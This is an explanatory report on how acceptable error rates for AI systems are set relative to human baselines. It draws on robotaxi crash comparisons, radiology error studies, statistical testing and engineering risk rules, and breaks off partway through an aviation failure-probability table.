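# How acceptable error rates for AI are set against human performance

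## What an acceptable error rate is and who decides it

An acceptable error rate is how often people will tolerate failure at a task. When an AI system takes over work that people already do imperfectly, such as reading X-rays, driving or selecting military targets, someone has to decide how often it may fail. The usual standard is the error rate of the people it replaces, but people may not tolerate the same rate from a machine. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked the staff of a Copenhagen radiology department how often a report on a knee X-ray may be wrong. The average answer was 11.3% for human readers and 6.8% for AI.

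An error rate is the number of failures of a specified kind divided by a specified exposure, such as crashes per million miles or missed cancers per 1,000 people screened. The human baseline is the measured error rate of the people whose task the machine takes over, for a particular group working under particular conditions. The threshold is the error rate above which someone refuses, restricts or withdraws the system.

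### Four choices behind every threshold

"No worse than a human driver" means little as a threshold until someone has chosen which failures to count, what measure of exposure to divide them by, which humans to compare with, and whose harm to include.

A crash rate can vary tenfold depending only on which crashes are counted. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) uses a US rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles, from a study that fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,500 drivers. Official figures for 2018 give about 2 per million. The sensors also detect low-speed bumps that do no damage, which the official figures leave out. If a developer counted every contact its cars made and compared that rate with the official one, a car that drives exactly like a person would appear to crash about ten times as often.

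Exposure matters just as much in air travel. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, use a rate of about one fatal accident per ten million flights. At that rate, someone who flies twice a year runs roughly a tenth of the yearly risk of driving on a motorway, while someone who flies twenty times a year on equally safe aircraft runs a risk of the same order as the motorist's. Whether flying counts as safer than motorway driving therefore depends on whether one measures risk per flight, per mile or per year of a particular person's life.

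The average driver is a poor model of good driving because national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall describes a car that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober", and estimates that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes 13.5 times per million miles, a third less than drivers as a whole. The baseline also varies with driving conditions. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, reports a death rate on national roads about five times the rate on motorways, so an automated system used on motorways might beat the all-roads average and still be worse than the people driving alongside it.

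Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on who gets hurt. Junietz and colleagues distinguish the users of an automated vehicle, who benefit from it, from other people on the road, who may not benefit and never agreed to the risk. A car could halve deaths among its passengers, kill somewhat more pedestrians, and still reduce total deaths. It would then meet the requirement of positive risk balance, under which automation must cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted that requirement as a condition of licensing. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, as DGITM quotes it, similarly requires that the system "overall not increase the level of risk" for the driver, the occupants and other road users. A regulator could read "overall" as allowing more risk for one group in exchange for less risk for another,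 or could insist that no group end up worse off.

### Why the same number of errors can mean different things

Suppose that 1,000 people undergo a scan and 50 of them have the disease. Two systems read the scans, and each makes 20 mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed (of 50) | 18 | 2 |
| Healthy people flagged (of 950) | 2 | 18 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (share of the ill correctly flagged) | 64% | 96% |
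| Specificity (share of the healthy correctly cleared) | 99.8% | 98.1% |

If one missed case does as much harm as ten false alarms, System A causes 182 units of harm and System B causes 38. System B is worse only if a false alarm does more harm than a miss, which is conceivable for a slow disease with a dangerous follow-up test. A single error rate can also make a useless system look good, since a program that called everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time but miss every case.

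Real systems show the same split. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared the two approaches on scans for bleeding in the brain. The AI services alone missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while radiologists who could see the AI's results missed 12 and raised 4. Of the 322 extra errors the AI made on its own, 289 were false alarms. A hospital might accept these errors if it only wanted to move likely bleeds to the front of the queue, but it would have to consider the 33 additional misses carefully if it wanted to do without the radiologist.

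The balance between false positives and false negatives also depends partly on a setting, so whoever chooses that setting decides part of what counts as an acceptable error rate. Software that reads mammograms typically produces a score, and someone picks the cut-off at which a woman is called back. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 examinations, pooled results at different cut-offs for one such product. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 9 reduced false positives from about 72% to 11% but increased false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%.

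### The forms a threshold takes

Most thresholds for AI take one of four forms. The most common in road transport is the parity standard, which requires the machine to do at least as well as a specified human. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the UN lane-keeping rule and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the conditions in which the system will operate. British law sets the standard at a careful and competent driver rather than an average one.

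A stricter form requires AI to be several times better than people. Goodall found commentators asking for automated cars that are 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers. The upper end of that range is probably out of reach in mixed traffic. American regulators have estimated that driver error contributes to 94% of crashes. Preventing all of those crashes would cut the crash rate about seventeenfold, but some would still happen because human drivers could run into the automated cars.

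An absolute target sets a maximum probability of failure without reference to human performance. Aircraft certification, for example, limits the probability of failures that would cause multiple deaths to about one in a billion per flight hour. Other rules require human judgement and give no number. United States policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no permitted rate of mistaken strikes.

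A parity standard gets stricter as human performance improves, while an absolute target stays the same. Junietz and colleagues, for example, expect safer conventional cars to raise the standard for automated ones. A parity standard also depends on accurate measurements of human performance. An absolute target avoids that problem, but the people who set one have to justify the number some other way, and they have drawn on an older argument about risk.

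### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour, and asking people

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident records to determine what risks society accepts. Starr reasoned that society had balanced benefit against harm through trial, error and correction, so the death rates of established technologies should show what people had settled for. Starr plotted risk of death against estimated economic benefit, with one curve for voluntary risks and another for involuntary ones, such as those of electric power. The gap between the curves led to the often-repeated finding that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

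The direction of that finding has held up better than the number. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's own data. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit and was placed arbitrarily on the axis. Starr had described risk as rising with the cube of benefit on both curves, but the best fits were a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no fixed ratio separates them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk and the chance to avoid it mattered, but they called any numerical ratio speculative.

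Later work found smaller differences between the risks people accept from different sources. Junietz and colleagues report a study by Fritzsche in which people accept a yearly risk of death of about one in 100,000 from their jobs, one in a million from train or plane crashes, and one in 10 million from chemical plants and nuclear power. Fritzsche found almost no limit to the risks people accept when they take them for pleasure.

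A deeper weakness of accident records, which Otway and Cohen also pointed out, is that they show what people put up with but not what those people knew or believed about the danger. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, for risk or for benefit. They then said how many times safer each would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become, and scored it on nine qualities such as newness and controllability. Half of the judgements were that the activity or technology should be safer. Two underlying dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the pattern. Dread attaches to risks that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and unfamiliarity covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly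 understood.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 exercise with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 items by risk had barely changed (a correlation of 0.83 with the original), and dread counted for more than it had in 1978. In 1978 people had wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but that link was not significant in the replication. Handguns ranked as the most dangerous item, yet respondents on average wanted their risk left about where it was, while the group that had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be almost eight times safer. The sample was small and the list included no AI system, but the answers suggest that a threshold for a new machine could not be worked out from its death rate alone.

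### Three engineering rules

Engineers needed rules they could apply to a particular machine. The European railway safety standard EN 50126 introduced three, which writers on automated driving have since borrowed.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a test from British law, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*. It comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and requires an owner to reduce a risk unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not. The test favours safety, because a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the gain.

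In many versions, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") applies only between two limits. Junietz and colleagues cite one proposal that sets the upper limit near the risk of dying on the road, about one in 10,000 a year, and the lower limit near the risk of being struck by lightning, about one in 10 million. For an automated car, such an upper limit amounts to parity with human drivers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP can be too strict for new technology, requiring further reductions in a risk that is already reasonable. It can also be too lax, allowing an immature system because nobody yet knows a practicable way to make it safer.

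The principle of "at least as good as the existing system", known by its French initials GAMAB or GAME, requires that a new system carry no more risk than a comparable one already in use. France's transport code applies this rule to automated road transport. The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), published by STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, explains how to show compliance. The comparison covers users, operating staff and third parties on the specific route or area. Where no comparable system exists, the operator may submit a dedicated safety study.

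The result of a comparison depends heavily on when it is made. Junietz and colleagues show that each new generation of airliner began with a higher fatal accident rate than the existing fleet and had the lowest rate within five to ten years. The early rates are based on few flights, but a regulator that had required parity from the first day, and could have measured it, might have grounded every new generation.

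Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten years old. One technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, because a person is assumed to face several such systems at once. With recent German death rates, the limit is about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. This is an absolute target, and a strict one for cars. The United States had 1.13 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2018, or about 113 per million people per year if each person drives 10,000 miles. Cars that matched that record would cause about 45 times as many deaths as MEM allows. The gap is narrower on motorways, where Junietz and colleagues found that the three rules gave broadly consistent answers, though still spread over a wide range.

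### Who decides, and when

Regulators can withhold approval before a system enters service. In France, an accredited body must first assess the safety of an automated transport system's design and operation. Regulators can also order repairs after sale. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, must act on defects that pose an "unreasonable risk", even in vehicles that meet its performance standards. Regulators can use either power without publishing an acceptable error rate. Goodall found in 2021 that no US state or federal rule barred automated vehicles whose crash rate exceeded a stated limit. Whether the state should set such a limit is disputed. When DGITM consulted the French industry, supporters of official targets argued that these would hold all systems to a consistent level of safety.

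Courts usually get involved after someone has been hurt, and decide whether the people responsible did enough to prevent it. Their rulings can stay in use for decades, as the 1949 coal board judgment has. Insurers act earlier, by deciding whether to cover a system and at what price. That decision has some force in California, where a company may not test automated vehicles without insurance and a bond.

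Buyers decide what error rate is acceptable when they choose a product, and again once they see it fail. The Copenhagen hospital spent almost a year planning its workflow and validated the software on local data, but its team began looking for an acceptable error rate only after the program misread the first patient's X-ray.

The public decides informally, by riding or refusing to ride, by voting and complaining, and by how it responds to the first accident. Junietz and colleagues warn that customers may still reject a risk level that is acceptable on scientific grounds, and that if a fatal crash happened by bad luck in a system's first days on the road, how the media reported it would be decisive.

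## Measuring human error and proving that a machine does better

A parity standard depends on measuring how often people and the machine fail at the same task. The machine's failures are usually easier to count because its operator logs them, while many human errors leave no record. Even when both counts are good, the difference between them could be due to chance, and some failures are so rare that no practical test would produce enough of them to compare.

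### Counting human crashes

American crash rates come mostly from police reports. About half of all crashes, and a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Some drivers don't report a crash because they want to protect their premiums, and others have damage below the legal reporting threshold, which is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas.

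Nobody knows exactly how many crashes go unreported. Goodall cites telephone surveys and database checks suggesting that official US records lacked 24% of injury crashes and 48% of crashes with only property damage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives two newer figures for unreported damage-only crashes on one web page, 60% and 69.7%, and attributes both to the same government report. These figures imply that the true number of such crashes is 2.5 or 3.3 times the reported number. Recent estimates for injury crashes agree much more closely, at about 32%, which is a good reason to base comparisons on injuries.

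Company records, by contrast, include very minor incidents. Since 2021 the regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 a crash meant any physical contact, and one company reported a car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. Automated cars also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light knock can exceed a damage threshold that the same knock to an ordinary car would not reach.

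Mismatched units can distort the comparison further. By Waymo's figures, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. A fleet that drove exactly like people would look about 75% more dangerous than human drivers if its rate were compared with the human rate for crashes.

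### The IIHS comparison, step by step

In *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger tried to compare human and machine drivers on the same basis. They started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the incident was not really a crash. They also excluded two with no usable description, leaving 736 crashes.

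The authors then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the side of the car. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. A crash was usually not reportable if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total, and included the maybes, which raised the machines' crash count.

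Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so a crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo. Its cars were involved in 89 of the 159 reportable crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver on board. The driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's driverless rate was 68% lower. Both rates exclude freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

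The result depends almost entirely on the judgement about which crashes people would report. The 736 crashes included 372 with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4 per million miles, or 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 judged sure to be reported would give 0.5, or 88% below it.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply written criteria to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still some 60% below the human rate.

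Jang's work also shows how much such judgements depend on what companies choose to write. The model classed 18% of airbag crashes as unreportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking a separate airbag field, but they had no such field for most other details. Tow-aways, which seem a more objective test of severity, are also misleading because fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, even though the automated car was usually stationary when it was hit.

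The results also varied by city.

| | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
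| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes, too few to support much of a conclusion. The advantage in San Francisco may be smaller partly because the human rate there covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where the streets are busier. A pooled rate can also mislead, because more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix and people's miles were spread differently. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives about 192 expected crashes, compared with 203 using the pooled rate. The reduction becomes 67%, so the mix of cities makes little difference here.

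None of this applies to other companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but outsiders can't judge whether that was many or few without knowing its mileage. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. In reportable rear-end crashes, for example, driverless cars were far more often the car in front. This method can show how machines crash differently from people, but not whether they crash more.

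### Waymo's own figures

In a September 2026 update, Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%. Waymo also reports the injury result as 841 fewer crashes, about 182 instead of the 1,023 that human drivers would have had. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, describes this as 841 injuries avoided, but the figure is for crashes, and a crash can injure several people.

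Waymo builds its human baseline differently from IIHS. It starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For its own cars, it counts every crash with an alleged injury, even one that nobody would have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's figures for both are roughly two and a half times higher, but the reductions are nearly identical, at 81% in Teoh and colleagues' study and 82% in Waymo's. That agreement is better evidence than either study alone, although both rely on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

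The two baselines can differ widely for a single city. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo and 1.27 according to the IIHS study. Adjusting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the smaller area and the extra weight on dense streets. A regulator setting a parity threshold for San Francisco would have to choose between two numbers that differ fivefold.

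Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says that its cities get no appreciable snow, that it cannot adjust for time of day, and that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit every city. The lack of adjustment for time of day probably makes Waymo look worse, since people crash more at night and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

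Empty cars complicate the comparison more seriously, because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang looked at the more severe crashes across all driverless operators and found that 28% injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

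Empty miles also put extra traffic on the road. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If that share had held in the IIHS study, counting only the miles with a passenger would put Waymo's rate at about 2.6 crashes per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 would still be higher, but the reduction would shrink from 68% to 37%.

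### Taking out drunk and distracted drivers

Both comparisons use the way people actually drive as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues call this legitimate but distinguish it from asking how well a person *could* drive. Answering that question requires crash rates for good driving, which cannot be calculated from police records because those records do not show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

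Goodall avoided this problem by using the in-car camera study, in which researchers had examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Drivers who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious accounted for about 18.7% of the driving but 12.3% of the crashes. Drivers overall therefore crashed about 1.5 times as often as these model drivers (18.7 divided by 12.3).

| Drivers included | Crashes per 100 million miles |
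|---|---|
| All | 2,020 |
| Sober | 2,010 |
| Not impaired in any way | 1,954 |
| Cautious | 1,479 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 1,347 |

Excluding drunk drivers barely changes the crash rate, while excluding distracted ones lowers it by a third. But these figures include low-speed bumps. For deaths, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites official data in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. A baseline of sober drivers would therefore be only slightly stricter for minor crashes but could be much stricter for deaths.

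If the one-third reduction also held for police-reported crashes, model drivers would have had about 2.7 of these crashes per million miles in the IIHS comparison. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be about 53% lower. But a machine that was only 20% better than the average driver would fail the stricter test, because it would crash more often than model drivers.

### Radiologists, and who decides what was there

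*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2017) gives an error rate for radiologists of 3 to 5% in everyday practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. Much of the difference arises because the everyday rate is calculated over all examinations, most of them normal, while the higher rate is the share of abnormal examinations in which a radiologist missed something.

The same radiologist can have a low error rate across everyday X-rays and a high one in a retrospective study of abnormal X-rays. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the radiologist misses 30 of those and wrongly flags 18 (2%) of the 900 normal ones. The radiologist's overall error rate is 4.8%, but the miss rate is 30%. Software that missed 10% of abnormal X-rays would look about twice as bad as the radiologist when compared with the everyday rate of 4.8%, and three times as good when compared with the retrospective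 rate of 30%.

Measured error rates also depend on how errors are found. In everyday work, an error is recorded only if a colleague notices it or the patient's illness reveals it. Retrospective reviewers find more, but they often know that a tumour later appeared and where, which makes a faint shadow on the earlier scan much easier to see. The everyday rate is therefore probably too low, and the retrospective rate may include missed signs that few radiologists could have spotted at the time.

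Experts also disagree about what a scan shows. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (Abujudeh et al., 2010), experienced radiologists reread scans that they or their colleagues had already reported. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%.

Someone still has to decide which reading was correct. A biopsy gives a firm answer, but doctors usually perform one only when a scan already looks suspicious. Following patients for a year or two catches many missed cancers, though some of those tumours will have grown since the scan. A vote by a panel of experts is quick, but the study then counts the panel's mistakes as correct answers. If the panel is wrong about 5% of scans, a flawless program will appear to make errors on 5% of them, and a program that makes the same mistakes as the panel will get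 a perfect score. A study scored this way cannot show that a machine is more accurate than the panel.

### Could the difference be chance?

After counting errors by both humans and machines, the next step is to estimate how much chance could have affected the counts. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over 50 million miles, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate.

Counts of independent events vary by roughly their square root. The square root of 64 is 8, or 12.5% of the count, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction. Because a count cannot fall below zero, statisticians usually multiply and divide it by a factor instead of adding and subtracting a margin. Here the factor is e^(1.96 × 0.125), or about 1.28, which gives a range of 50 to 82 crashes. Dividing the count and its range by 203 gives a ratio of 0.32, with an interval from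 0.25 to 0.40. Teoh and colleagues report the same figures. The human data add almost no uncertainty because they include about 900,000 crashes.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. Misjudged reports would also have to be very common to close it. The authors set aside 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor to report, and 139 of those (45%) would have to have been reportable to bring Waymo up to the human rate. Some probably were, since the company reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the authors set aside across all operators.

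Conclusions are much weaker for categories with few crashes. Austin's two crashes are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. Data from more driving have since settled that question, at least for injuries. Waymo now counts 9 cyclist injury crashes, where it would have expected 65 at the human rate.

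### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among driverless Waymo cars, but the true risk of one could still be above zero. A simple formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit for that risk.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

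(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 operations without a death, for example, the true death rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They treated each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which would have to be free of deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and each death would increase the distance required.

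| Deaths | Upper bound after 271 million miles (per 100 million) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but they have been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo was not to blame, but crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes regardless of fault.

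The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one involvement, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none, so the study's record of no fatal crashes is weak evidence that the fleet is safer. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six involvements. Zero or one would be good evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, while two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard.

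Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. It does have enough data for the wider category of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Its cars had about 3 of these, where human drivers would have had 58. Cars with so few severe crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference.

Pooling miles in this way assumes that the machine stays the same, but its software changes. Waymo combines data from every version it has used on the road, because splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Strictly speaking, the total describes the average of past versions, not the current one. The human baseline also changes. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars improved.

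### Showing "better" and showing "not worse"

A superiority test checks whether the machine makes fewer errors than the human baseline. A non-inferiority test checks whether it is worse by more than a margin that the testers fixed in advance. If radiologists miss 10% of cancers and a hospital will accept software that misses up to 12%, the margin is two percentage points. Testers must show that the software misses fewer than 10% of cancers to establish superiority, or no more than 12% to establish non-inferiority.

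| | Cancers in the test | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Better than 10%? | Within the 12% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,000 | 80 | 6.3–9.7% | Shown | Shown |
| Program B | 1,000 | 95 | 7.7–11.3% | Not shown | Shown |
| Program C | 1,000 | 105 | 8.6–12.4% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Program D | 10,000 | 1,100 | 10.4–11.6% | Not shown | Shown |

Program D's entire interval lies between 10% and 12%, so it passes the non-inferiority test even though it is clearly worse than the radiologists. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable in return for something else, such as lower cost or faster results. Program C is not significantly different from the radiologists, because its interval includes 10%, but it fails the non-inferiority test because the interval also extends past 12%. A study can easily find "no significant difference"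 just because it is small.

Both tests need far more data when failures are rare and the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% less deadly than human drivers would have to be driven 11 billion miles to show the improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it. If the car were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion. The distance is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so larger improvements take far fewer miles to prove. By the same formula, a car that halved deaths would need about 1.1 billion miles.

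Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority testing as a way to reduce the test mileage required. If regulators accepted a death rate up to 10% above the human one, a car whose true death rate was 20% below the human one would need about 5 billion test miles instead of 11 billion. That is still far more than any company could drive before release.

### Failures too rare to test for

Directly demonstrating aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

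Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about software and ruled out an obvious way around it. An engineer might write several versions of a program, test each to a modest level, and multiply their failure rates. That works only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence at such low rates would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

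Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. A program that has run for 100,000 hours without failing therefore has about a 50% chance of surviving another 100,000 hours, which is far short of a billion hours.

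A safety researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The researcher prefers to ask how much driving adds to the confidence already justified by careful design. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and see a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the bad case falls to about 1.4%. If they had started at 50-50, it would still be 11%. The conclusion depends heavily on the starting confidence, so the evidence for that confidence needs as much scrutiny as the mileage.

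Some of the evidence that a machine does better comes from analysing its design. Engineers can test individual parts to moderate levels of reliability and then work out which combinations of failures would be dangerous. If two sensors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of those failures have a shared cause, such as fog or a bug in software they both use, the rate becomes one in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. The analysis is useful mainly for showing engineers where to look for shared causes, and it will underestimate the failure rate if they miss any.

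Simulation and track tests can produce dangerous situations much more often than ordinary driving does. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports using both to test an open-source driving system. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as people, and the tests uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations. These tests can expose a poor system with very little driving, but it is harder to show that a good system is good enough, because the result depends on how realistically the simulation reproduces other road users and rare events. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when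 it replaced the other driver. This kind of test can show whether the software avoids human mistakes, but it doesn't cover mistakes that only a machine would make.

Any uncertainty left at release has to be resolved on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as data comes in. Teoh and colleagues want the US government to require mileage reports from every operator, because reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. With good data, monitoring can catch some problems quickly. At Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, 10 million miles would produce about 13 reportable crashes. A faulty update that doubled the rate would produce about 26, a rise that chance alone would very rarely cause. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so such a fault could show up within weeks. But if the same update doubled a death rate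 of one per 100 million miles, expected deaths over those 10 million miles would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2, and the record would most likely show none with or without the fault.

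## Aviation: failure probabilities fixed in advance

Aircraft regulators avoid much of the difficulty of measuring human performance because their main limit on failures is absolute. Before an aircraft enters service, its makers must show that dangerous failures will occur less often than a fixed rate per flight hour. The permitted rate is lower for failures that could do more harm.

### The scale of severity and probability

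The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). European regulators use the same terms and values. Engineers first list the aircraft's "failure conditions", the dangerous or inconvenient states that failures and errors could cause. They then classify each condition by its effects, and the class determines how often it is allowed to occur.

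| Class | Effects | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
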